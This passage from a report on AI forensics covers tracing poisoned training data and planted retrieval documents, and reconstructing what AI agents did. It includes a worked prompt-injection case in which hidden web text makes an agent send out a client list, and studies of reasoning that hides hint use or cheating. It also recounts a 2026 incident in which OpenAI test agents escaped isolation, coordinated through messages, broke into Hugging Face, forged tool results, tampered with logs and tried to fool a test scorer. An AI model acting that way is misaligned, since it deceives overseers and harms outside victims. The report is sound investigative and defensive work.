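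### Eliminating innocent data

Shan and colleagues designed Poison Forensics around the fact that poisoned examples act as a group. The method starts with the whole training set and repeatedly discards groups of examples that did not contribute to the attack.

For each example, the program first calculates a gradient that estimates how the model's last layer would change if the model forgot that example. It then splits the examples into two groups, putting those with similar gradients together. To test a group, it trains a copy of the model to answer "don't know" to everything in that group while keeping its answers to everything else. This is a rough form of unlearning, which means removing the effect of some data without retraining from scratch.

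The investigator then gives the copy the input that caused the incident. If the copy is at least as confident in the attacker's answer as before, the group didn't contribute to the attack, and the program discards it. The program repeats the process on the remaining data until it can't discard any more.

In one test, the original model gave the attacker's answer with a loss of 0.09 (about 91% confidence). Making the model forget an innocent group lowered the loss to 0.02 (98%), while making it forget a poisoned group raised the loss to 6.91 (about 0.1%). A gap that wide almost always makes it clear which group the program should discard.

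| Attack | Training data | Precision | Recall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch as a trigger | 50,000 small photographs | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 minutes |
| Specially designed patch as a trigger | 2.6 million photographs of faces | 99.8% | 99.9% | 3.5 hours |
| Glasses as a trigger | 762 photographs of faces | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 minutes |
| Invisible changes to correctly labelled images | 50,000 small photographs | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 minutes |
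| Malware disguised as harmless software | 600,000 software samples | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 minutes |

The few poisoned examples it missed had little effect. When the researchers repeated the glasses attack without them, its success rate fell by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they left out the same number of randomly chosen poisoned examples. Schoepf's warning about missed poison is less worrying if the missed examples were mostly ineffective.

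The method also held up against attackers who knew how it worked. Shan and colleagues tried moving the poisoned face photographs closer to the clean ones, to make the two harder to separate. This cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28%, but the method's precision was still 96%.

Its accuracy may not carry over to language models, partly because the image attacks with a trigger used far more poison. In the first test in the table, about 5,000 of the 50,000 photographs were poisoned, and the method wrongly flagged about 25 of the clean ones, or 0.055%. If the same rates applied to 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, it would find 247 of them but also flag about 55,000 clean ones. This calculation is only illustrative, since nobody has run the method at that scale, but it shows why a precision of 99.5% should be reported together with the share of poison in the test.

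Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) later pointed out in *UTrace* that an attacker can evade the method by exploiting the considerable difference between its quick form of unlearning and training without the data. They also examined a related approach that unlearns one data supplier's contribution at a time. In an idealised setting, even perfect unlearning failed when two suppliers held copies of the same poison. The attack still worked after the investigator removed either contribution, because the other copy remained, so both suppliers looked innocent.

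The tool UTrace compares the gradient of the bad answer with the gradients of each supplier's training examples. It scores each supplier using only the supplier's most relevant examples, because an average over thousands of harmless ones would hide a few poisoned ones. The UTrace paper reports that the tool worked against ten attacks on image, text and malware classifiers.

UTrace can also save compressed gradients during training, so investigators can use it after the data is gone. This could matter a great deal because, as *ToxScreen* (2026) notes, an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data, and people who examine a published model often never had access to it. Without the data, an investigator could use the compressed gradients to point to a particular data supplier, but could not read the offending example or show it to a court.

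Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, extend poison forensics to models that several participants train together without pooling their data. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) reports that grouping methods fail for code-completion models because attackers write the poisoned code to look harmless. It proposes tracing the bad code through the structure and meaning it shares with the poisoned examples.

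### Finding a planted document in a retrieval store

The search is much easier if the bad advice came from a document that the assistant looked up. Training spreads the effect of an example across billions of weights, whereas a retrieved passage appears word for word in the context window. If the firm logged the retrieved passages, investigators may have ten of them to check instead of 100 million documents. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list reconstructing retrieval poisoning among the tasks for grey-box access, so the advice firm could do it without the supplier's help.

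The firm can remove one passage at a time and replay the client's question. If the assistant recommends the fraudulent product in 30 of 50 replays with all ten passages, but in only one of 50 without the seventh, the seventh passage is very likely part of the cause. Testing all ten this way takes 550 replays and no retraining.

Removing one passage at a time won't work if the attacker planted two that say the same thing, for the same reason that unlearning fails when the poison is duplicated. The firm should also test each passage on its own. If the behaviour needs two passages together, there are only 45 pairs to test.

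*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a system that automates part of this work. It repeats the search behind the bad answer and uses a language model to identify poisoned passages among the results. It then removes them and searches again, which can bring up planted passages that ranked lower the first time. The language model can misjudge a passage or follow instructions hidden in it, so the firm should confirm the result with replays.

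A passage can also be necessary for the bad answer without being malicious. If the model has a backdoor, a harmless product sheet might happen to contain the trigger phrase, and removing the sheet would stop the steering. To check, the firm can give the same question and passages to an unrelated model. If that model also recommends the product, the passage is probably enough to cause the steering. If only the suspect model does, the supplier should examine the model, although models also differ in how easily documents steer them.

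Once the firm has identified a planted document, the document's upload record may show which account added it and when. If someone has since deleted the document, the firm will need an earlier snapshot of the store.

### Finding out who changed the data, and when

Attribution methods can identify suspicious examples but not who added them. To find that out, investigators need provenance records, which document where an item came from, who changed it and when. They need these records for datasets, software packages and adapters (small files of additional weights that change how a base model behaves).

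If each release has a bill of materials, investigators can start by comparing the list for the last version that behaved normally with the list for the first one that didn't, and concentrate on the differences. A list of names and version numbers may not show that a file was replaced, so it should also include each item's hash and the address it came from.

Investigators can use dates to rule out most of the data with little effort, since a model can't have learned from an example added after its training ended. Suppose the supplier's March model was clean, its April model steers clients toward the fraudulent product, and the supplier added 40,000 fine-tuning examples between the two. If 250 of those are poisoned, a method with the error rates from Shan and colleagues' photograph test would flag 247 of them and only about 22 harmless examples. The method could therefore work well on this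 set, even though it would be useless on 100 million documents.

This shortcut works only if the March model is clean. The absence of complaints in March is weak evidence of that, since perhaps nobody had used the trigger yet. The supplier should run the prompts from the incident on its saved March model before it rules out the older data.

The supplier then has to find out how the poisoned examples got in. Access logs can show which account wrote to the dataset, but an attacker may have stolen that account. Version-control systems such as Git record an author and date for each change, but whoever makes the change can set both. The server's log of when it received the change is harder to falsify.

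Other companies may hold useful records. Staeves and colleagues point out that anyone involved in acquiring a dataset may still have the raw data, and that datasets often carry metadata that isn't used in training but can identify a source. Buyers often measure a dataset's quality before or after they acquire it, and outside labelling services may have records of their work. If the data broker's copy is clean but the copy it delivered to the supplier isn't, somebody probably changed the data after delivery.

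Software packages need the same checks. The developers of PyTorch, a popular library for building AI models, announced that a malicious package had reached people who used the pip installer to get the library's nightly test version for Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022. The test version depended on a component called torchtriton, which the developers hosted themselves. Someone had uploaded a different package with the same name to the Python Package Index, the main public repository for Python software, and pip installed that one instead. The malicious package collected information from users' machines, including login keys, and sent it to an outside server.

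The developers published the dates and the hash of the malicious program, so an organisation could check its installation logs for those six days and then look for the file. A bill of materials that listed only "torchtriton" would have looked normal, because the name was correct and only its source and contents were wrong. Deleting the package didn't undo the theft of the keys, so an affected AI developer also had to check whether anyone had used them to alter its datasets or models.

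## Reconstructing what an AI agent did

Poisoned training data could explain why the advice firm's assistant recommended a fraudulent product. But the assistant had to call a tool to make the unauthorised transaction, so investigators also need to know what it read before the call, what its permissions allowed, and whose instruction, if anyone's, it was following.

Investigators can seldom answer these questions from a single action. An agent that opens a client file and later sends an email may be doing its job both times. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) therefore treats the sequence of actions as the unit of harm. The sequence includes what the agent retrieved, which policy the software checked, which person it consulted and where the command ran.

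### Merging the agent's records with other logs

Investigators start with the agent's trace, its configuration and permissions at the time, and its stored memory, which may contain a note from weeks earlier that influenced its actions. A guide to agent incidents from the trade publication SC Media adds a record of who delegated authority to the agent and a log of what its outputs triggered in other systems. Investigators also need the logs of every system the agent accessed, such as file servers, payment services and the login service.

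A log can record an action and still be of little use if it leaves out the details. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a database call logged without the query or the data it returned. An auditor can see that the agent called the database, but not whether it read one client's record or all of them.

To merge the logs, the investigator converts all times to one time zone and corrects for clocks that run fast or slow. The investigator can measure the error by comparing the times that two logs give for the same event. Identifiers, such as a request number that both the agent and the payment service recorded, link entries more reliably than times do. Each line of the timeline should cite its original log so that an opposing expert can check it. The investigator should mark gaps instead of filling them with guesses.

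SC Media recommends working backward from the harmful event to the point where the agent first departed from its task. Agents can make hundreds of calls within seconds, so investigators usually need software to trace them. *Agent ATO* (2026) presents a tool that lays out a coding agent's commands in order and colours them by purpose, such as searching, reading or writing. The tool builds this timeline from the agent's event logs, so it would omit any action the logs don't include.

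*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) attributes failed reconstructions to logs that are unstructured, incomplete, scattered and open to alteration. It proposes software that writes a linked, tamper-evident record of every decision, so that an auditor can see which records are missing. This would help investigators reconstruct actions that pass through the software, but not the actions of a thief who uses the agent's password from another computer.

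Logs may also expire before anyone asks for them. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, companies typically keep such logs for 90 days. OpenAI notified Australia of one breach after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm another.

### The OpenClaw study

Gruber and Hilgert (2026) believe their paper, *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant. They examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source program that runs on the user's machine. It takes requests through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and can send emails, control a browser and run commands.

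They read the source code to learn where the program stores its data. They then installed the program on a virtual machine, performed one action at a time and saved an image of the disk after each. Comparing consecutive images showed which files each action had created, deleted, renamed or changed. Finally, they checked the recovered content against what they had entered.

They sorted the traces into five groups:

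| Group | What they recovered | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | The model's written reasoning or a summary of it, and changes of model | Only what the model's supplier chose to send |
| Identity and configuration | Settings, files describing the agent's role and limits, credentials, and older copies of the settings | The full instructions and tool descriptions sent to the model |
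| Knowledge and recall | Daily notes, long-term memory and facts about the user | The exact text the model read at a given moment |
| Communication | Messages, attachments and, for some apps, the sender's identity | Sender details vary by app |
| Actions and effects | Tool calls with their results, scheduled tasks, and work handed to other agents | Some records of handed-over work disappear within about an hour |

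Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the study's groups as context, configuration, execution, model interaction and scheduling. These cover much the same records as Gruber and Hilgert's groups, but Gruber and Hilgert count scheduled tasks as actions and give communication its own group.

The best source was OpenClaw's session transcript, a file that contains the messages, reasoning and tool calls. Each call has an identifier that also appears in the program's runtime log, so a call in the log but missing from the transcript may mean that someone edited the transcript. But OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours, so an investigator who arrives two days later may have no log to compare with the transcript. Deleted conversations are easier to recover because the program only renames the file.

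Transcripts can also mislead. When OpenClaw hands part of a task to a temporary helper agent, called a subagent, the subagent's transcript labels the main agent's instructions as coming from the "user". An investigator who didn't know this could wrongly attribute those instructions to a person.

The memory files on disk may have changed since the incident. Investigators can partly rebuild earlier versions from the transcript, which includes the edits the agent made with its file tools but not changes the user made directly.

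The most serious limit was nondeterminism. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every condition they could control, but OpenClaw still behaved differently between runs. When they asked for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of regular tasks. They attribute this to random sampling, small differences in the text assembled for the model, and changing responses from outside services. The layout of files and settings stayed the same, but the reasoning, the choice of tools and the agent's notes varied.

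An investigator can therefore use the study to decide where to look, but the lack of a scheduled job doesn't show that nobody asked for a reminder. Gruber and Hilgert add that even with a complete record of the inputs, there may be more than one explanation for what the agent did.

They tested one version on one operating system and didn't examine main memory or network traffic. They also checked the five groups against published lists of traces from AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and the ChatGPT mobile app. Every AI-specific trace fitted one of the groups, but this is weak support for the grouping because the ChatGPT app isn't an agent and AutoGen's list had no traces under reasoning or actions.

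### An example: a file sent to an outsider

Suppose an employee of the advice firm asks an agent to summarise a web page about an investment fund. Hidden text on the page tells AI agents to send a client list to an outside address, and the agent does so. The firm's web traffic passes through a gateway called a proxy, which in this case saves the content as well as the addresses. The table gives corrected times.

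| Time | Step | Agent's own record | Independent record | What the independent record proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:05 | The employee asks for a summary | The request | Messaging service's log | The employee's account sent the request, which didn't mention clients |
| 10:02:11 | The agent opens the page | Tool call and page text | Proxy log and saved page | The agent's server received the hidden instruction |
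| 10:02:19 | The model decides to follow the instruction | Written reasoning | None | Nothing; this step rests on the agent's own account |
| 10:02:24 | The agent opens the client list | Tool call | File server's log | The agent's account opened that file |
| 10:02:31 | The agent sends the file | Tool call and a "success" reply | Proxy log and saved upload | The agent's server sent the client list to the outside address |
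| 10:02:40 | The employee receives a summary | The reply | Messaging service's log | The reply didn't mention the client list |

Web traffic is encrypted, so many proxies record only addresses and amounts of data. Investigators would then also have to rely on the agent's trace for the text of the page, and use the size of the upload to infer what the agent sent.

The agent's clock ran 45 seconds fast, so its trace gives 10:02:56 as the time it opened the page. The proxy recorded the upload at 10:02:31. An investigator who merged the logs without correcting the clock would conclude that the upload happened 25 seconds before the agent opened the page, and might rule out the page as the cause. The investigator can detect the error by comparing the trace with independent records of when the agent opened the page and the file, both of which are 45 seconds earlier than the times in the trace.

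In the TechRadar article, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and the receiving system's log as evidence. This is sound advice, since the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 tried to tamper with logs, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). But a log is independent only if the agent couldn't change it, so if the agent had administrator rights on the proxy, the firm would need another source.

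No log can confirm the decision at 10:02:19, but replays can provide evidence for it. The firm can run the task with and without the hidden text, as with a suspect passage in a retrieval store, but using dummy tools that don't send anything. If the agent tried to send the list in 34 of 50 runs with the text and none of 50 without it, the text was very probably the cause. The rate without the text could still be as high as 6%, by the earlier formula for clean replays.

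### Telling four causes apart

The file server's log could look the same if the employee had ordered the transfer, the agent had followed a prompt injection on the page, a thief had used the agent's credentials, or the agent had sent the list unprompted. Guidance that NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published in October 2026 depends on these distinctions. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies treat actions that result from a prompt injection or a planted backdoor as instructed, so investigators must rule out an attacker before they call an event a control incident.

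Stolen credentials are usually the easiest cause to recognise. The file server's log contains an action, often from an unfamiliar network address, that has no matching tool call in the agent's trace. The mismatch could also mean that someone deleted the call from the trace, so the investigator should check whether the request came from the agent's server. If it did, records of the programs running on that server may show whether the agent or an intruder made the request.

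An operator's instruction may be in the agent's standing instructions, a scheduled task or a note in its memory rather than in the latest message, and the investigator has to find out who wrote it and when. Even a clear order from an employee's account doesn't prove that the employee gave it. If a thief used the account, the agent's trace would look like an ordinary request, and only the messaging service's login records would point to the theft, for example by showing a login from an unknown device a minute earlier.

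Investigators need to find the text that the agent followed to establish a prompt injection. They should search every web page, email, document and tool result the agent read. They should also search its memory, because the agent may have saved a hidden instruction there last week and acted on it today, after the original page had disappeared.

Investigators establish that an agent acted without instructions largely by ruling out other explanations. Logs kept outside the agent must confirm that it took the action, and a complete record of what it read must contain no instruction to do so. The finding is stronger if the agent repeats the behaviour in replays with no suspicious text. If part of the record of what it read is missing, investigators can only report that the cause is unknown.

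Gruber and Hilgert's scale for agents' actions allows for this. It classes an action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. Ambiguous instructions could cause many disputes. If the employee had written "send the fund's managers whatever they need", the firm could argue that the agent went too far, while the agent's supplier could argue that the agent did as it was told.

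### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In the example, the chain of thought is the only record of why the agent sent the file. Researchers often test such reasoning by putting a hint to the answer in the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models frequently used the hint without mentioning it. A prompt injection is also input text that changes the output, so an agent might follow one without any sign of it in its reasoning.

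Anthropic researchers describe a related problem in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They trained models in settings where cheating could earn a high score. The models learned to cheat but in most cases almost never mentioned it in their reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites a 2026 study that calls some reasoning "performative", because the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

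Asking the agent afterwards why it acted is unlikely to help. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that models' written reasoning influences their outputs, but that models don't acknowledge this influence. It also cites a 2025 finding that models trained while someone monitored their reasoning can write harmless-looking reasoning and still behave harmfully.

Investigators often can't get an agent's full reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert note that the suppliers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return only summaries and an encrypted version of it. They found the summaries from one Gemini model insightful, but an investigator can't check a summary against the original without the supplier's help. SC Media therefore tells response teams to plan for a "decision trace", which records what the agent had available at each step, what it selected and what came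 back. The agencies' guidance calls for keeping reasoning traces, but it is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, which are more likely to have them.

Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, accepts in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that not everything in a chain of thought should be taken at face value, but argues that it may contain enough information for developers to monitor their models. It suggests thinking of the reasoning as a scratchpad that helps the model with long or complicated tasks. A second METR article (2025) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which models had to solve a hard science problem while disguising their reasoning as work on another subject. The models struggled to fool the AI model monitoring them.

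One reply to the Anthropic findings on the forum LessWrong similarly argues that a model can use a hint without writing anything down because this takes so little reasoning, but that a long plan is harder to hide. If this is right, written reasoning should reveal more about an agent that searched for a password, tested it and used it to move money than about an agent that obeyed one sentence on a web page.

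The reliability of the reasoning also varies between models and tasks, according to *Lie to Me* (2026), so investigators should test the model involved in the incident. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) suggests changing a reasoning step that ought to matter and checking whether the output changes as expected. In the example, someone with enough access could change the reasoning so that it rejects the page's request. If the agent still opened the client list, the written reasoning would be weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

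Investigators can also check individual statements in the agent's reasoning against independent logs. If the reasoning refers to a password in a particular file, it can lead investigators to a file they might have overlooked, and the file server's log can show whether the agent opened it. Logs can't confirm a statement about motive in the same way, so investigators should treat it as a lead until replays support it.

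If an agent's reasoning doesn't mention a prompt injection, that is only weak evidence that there wasn't one. Suppose investigators consider a prompt injection and an uninstructed action equally likely, and that the model mentions an injection 60% of the time when it follows one. If the reasoning doesn't mention an injection, the chance that there was one falls from 50% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or 29%, which is far too high to rule it out.

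### From an account to a person

The timeline identifies the account that acted, but the firm also needs to know which person or organisation was behind it. SC Media recommends starting with the acting agent's credential and tracing each delegation back, through any other agents, to the person who first authorised the work. It suggests an organisation should be able to do this for any active agent within two minutes.

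Shared service accounts often make this impossible. A service account belongs to software, and several agents may use the same one. SC Media's *Why AI Agents Need an Identity Model, Not Just an API Key* gives the example of an expenses system whose log shows that the agents' account made a request, but not whose expense claim prompted it. If 12 of the advice firm's agents shared an account, the file server's entry at 10:02:24 could refer to any of them. Investigators could look for the matching tool call in the 12 traces, but that would again mean relying on the agents' own records. Network addresses would help only if the agents ran on different machines.

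In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 43% of organisations used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents operate under human identities, according to ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents*. Using human identities may be worse for an investigation, because the log attributes the agent's actions to an employee who may have done nothing. In the same survey, 68% couldn't clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites an Arkose Labs survey of 300 business leaders in which only 26% were very confident they could prove an agent had caused an incident. Security companies commissioned or ran both surveys and benefit if the problem looks large, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

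A better arrangement gives each agent its own identity and a short-lived credential that also names the person the agent is acting for. The file server can then record both names itself. Saul (2026), who runs Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, advises organisations to catalogue their service accounts, keys and delegation tokens before an incident. Some agents exist for only one task and are gone before anyone notices a problem. For these, SC Media's *The hidden identity challenge of agentic AI* recommends recording who created the agent, what permissions it had, which other agents it started and when it ended.

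An outside victim has even less evidence. Stojan reports that 97.7% of the agent sessions that Arkose Labs classified as legitimate carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. A website owner might have only a network address that belongs to a cloud company, and would need that company's records to identify the customer.

Even when the firm can name everyone involved, several people may share responsibility. In the example, the employee asked for a summary, an outsider wrote the hidden text, and an administrator gave the agent access to the client list. The firm also allowed the agent to send files to unknown addresses without approval. The report should list these contributions separately, with the evidence for each, because a court may divide the blame differently from the firm.

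## How the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 was investigated

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. Nobody had instructed them to, which makes the intrusion a control incident. Hugging Face couldn't tell this from its own records, where the agents looked like an outside attacker.

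Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers each investigated the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described what the intruder had done to the company's systems. OpenAI traced the activity through its own records and asked the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. Meanwhile, Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR to study how the agents had behaved and reasoned. OpenAI and the outside team published their reports on 26 August.

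| Inquiry | Main evidence | What it could not see | What it left out or had to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 17,600 recovered actions and its own security alerts | Which model ran the agents, what they were trying to achieve, and anything inside OpenAI | Names of the commercial models that refused to analyse the logs |
| OpenAI | Server logs, agents' transcripts and training records | Hugging Face's internal records, except what Hugging Face shared | The name of another company whose service the agents used |
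| Greenblatt and METR | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged | OpenAI's systems, the main model, and nearly everything before 7 July or after 13 July | How OpenAI trained the main model, how many agents it ran, and most word-for-word quotations from their reasoning |

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and related alerts together revealed the intrusion. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Three days later it announced that an intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement.

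The log of the intruder's actions had more than 17,000 entries, so Hugging Face used AI models to analyse it. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own machines. Agents built on this model put together a timeline, extracted indicators of compromise, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity.

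Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days. The approach also meant that the stolen credentials in the log never left the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. The advice is sensible, but the disclosure doesn't include an error rate for the analysis or details of how much of it staff checked.

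Hugging Face later published a fuller timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from the agents' own logs, which it recovered from a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. This may be why the timeline begins two days before the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers. The total includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so it may omit some that the agents ran elsewhere.

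Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face found no unauthorised software in anything it had shipped, and no bulk copying of databases from the machines it examined. He points out that data could still have left the company. OpenAI later reported that its agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private collections of source code.

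On 16 July, Hugging Face also couldn't tell whether the model behind the attack was a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or one with public weights. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls Hugging Face's first account the victim's view. OpenAI had the records that could identify the agents, but it didn't yet know that it was involved.

### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

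The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. Its report lists several signs from the preceding months that the isolation wasn't working.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to a shared internal service, the earliest case OpenAI has found |
| 12 May | An agent uses the service to leave a message for other agents |
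| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the messages, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover that agents have gained administrator access to the service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
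| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down ExploitGym |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence and find that it matches |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were involved |

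The alert on 19 July concerned unusual account activity inside OpenAI's research systems and gave no indication that Hugging Face was involved. OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. Its investigators found that the agents had been storing files in an account at another company, and they saved copies of the files before having them removed. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face.

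Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion. It also told OpenAI that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because the agents had found some of their Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where others could have found them too. The server name and the storage account made a coincidence very unlikely.

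The two companies might have made this connection sooner. They were in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI was asking as a possible victim. If their security teams had compared indicators of compromise that day, Hugging Face might have recognised the OpenAI server name, although OpenAI's report doesn't give the date Hugging Face first saw it. OpenAI could then have stopped the tests before 19 July, when agents gained administrator control over part of its own research systems.

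To prevent the intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had to act on the earlier signs, because contact on 17 July would have come too late. The attacking agents came from tests that started on or after 7 July, so a longer suspension after the discovery on 5 July would have prevented this particular attack. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand at the time how significant the agents' messages were, and it concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

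In May, agents had also used other people's exposed credentials to create files on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. But Hugging Face could have looked for similar misuse if OpenAI had noticed the activity and warned the company.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it now runs on agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be true, but OpenAI expanded that monitoring after studying this incident and does not give a false-alarm rate in its report. An alert is also useful only if it leads to a decision. Responders received an alert on 27 June and found the agents' messages, but the test continued.

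### Six days on OpenAI's premises

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let the outside team answer seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they worked together and whether they tried to hide their actions. The agreement covered events from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited the team back twice because the first datasets left too many questions unanswered.

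Greenblatt and the METR researchers couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for data, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had encrypted the research model after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team therefore couldn't rerun the research model's tasks with one condition changed, such as removing the messages from other agents, to see whether it would still attack Hugging Face.

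#### Checking for missing transcripts

On the first visit, the team received about 280 transcripts. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that favours agents already known to have taken part. To find out how much was missing, the researchers picked messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one.

They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack to an agent in the set. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. Before the third visit, OpenAI ran a much simpler search for transcripts containing the address of the main message board and collected 1,196. The two sets overlapped somewhat and together held about 1,300 transcripts.

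This time the researchers traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the set, including 93 that they traced to the exact action that sent the message. With only one miss in 100, they could be 95% confident that the agents in the set wrote at least about 95% of the messages. Some transcripts were incomplete, so the team estimates that it covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

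The larger set changed the findings. The researchers had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but on the third visit they learned that it was part of an agent's name. They also discovered then that some agents had made false tool results appear in their transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times, but no times for individual actions. The researchers looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, such as a date in a web server's reply, and estimated the times in between. They checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved, and found some errors in their implementation. The timeline is accurate enough to show when hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face, but it may put nearly simultaneous actions in the wrong order.

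#### Using a model that took part

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the team couldn't have read them all in six days. It used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, with about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI. The model's safety filters interfered with the work at first, but OpenAI supplied a version without the cybersecurity filters. Commercial models' filters had also interfered at Hugging Face, which had no such arrangement with a supplier at the time.

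The model made serious mistakes, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was analysing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers had another copy of the model review the case, and it suggested that the first summary might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

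The model that Greenblatt and the METR researchers used to analyse the evidence had a conflict of interest, because it had also run some of the agents in the attack. They checked passages by hand where they could and didn't catch the model lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. Hugging Face avoided this problem by luck when it used GLM-5.2, because it didn't yet know whose model it was investigating. An outside team in the same position should have a second, unrelated model repeat at least a sample of the analysis.

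### What the agents were after

In late July, OpenAI reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a first-person account of the findings, describes starting from the same assumption about their motive and having to abandon it.

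The agents' messages didn't fit this explanation. Each ExploitGym task asks for a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent has broken into the target program. Within hours of setting up the main message board, agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, so they no longer needed to steal one. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym, and they concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Much of their later activity was meant to fool that scorer, and they hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face.

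The scale of this effort is clear from the final set of evidence. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt and the METR researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
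| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons. When the model had to pick the main one, it chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records of other attempts for about 30%. The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and the reasons are hard to separate because a record of another attempt could contain both a solution and clues about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the scorer's check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had generated.

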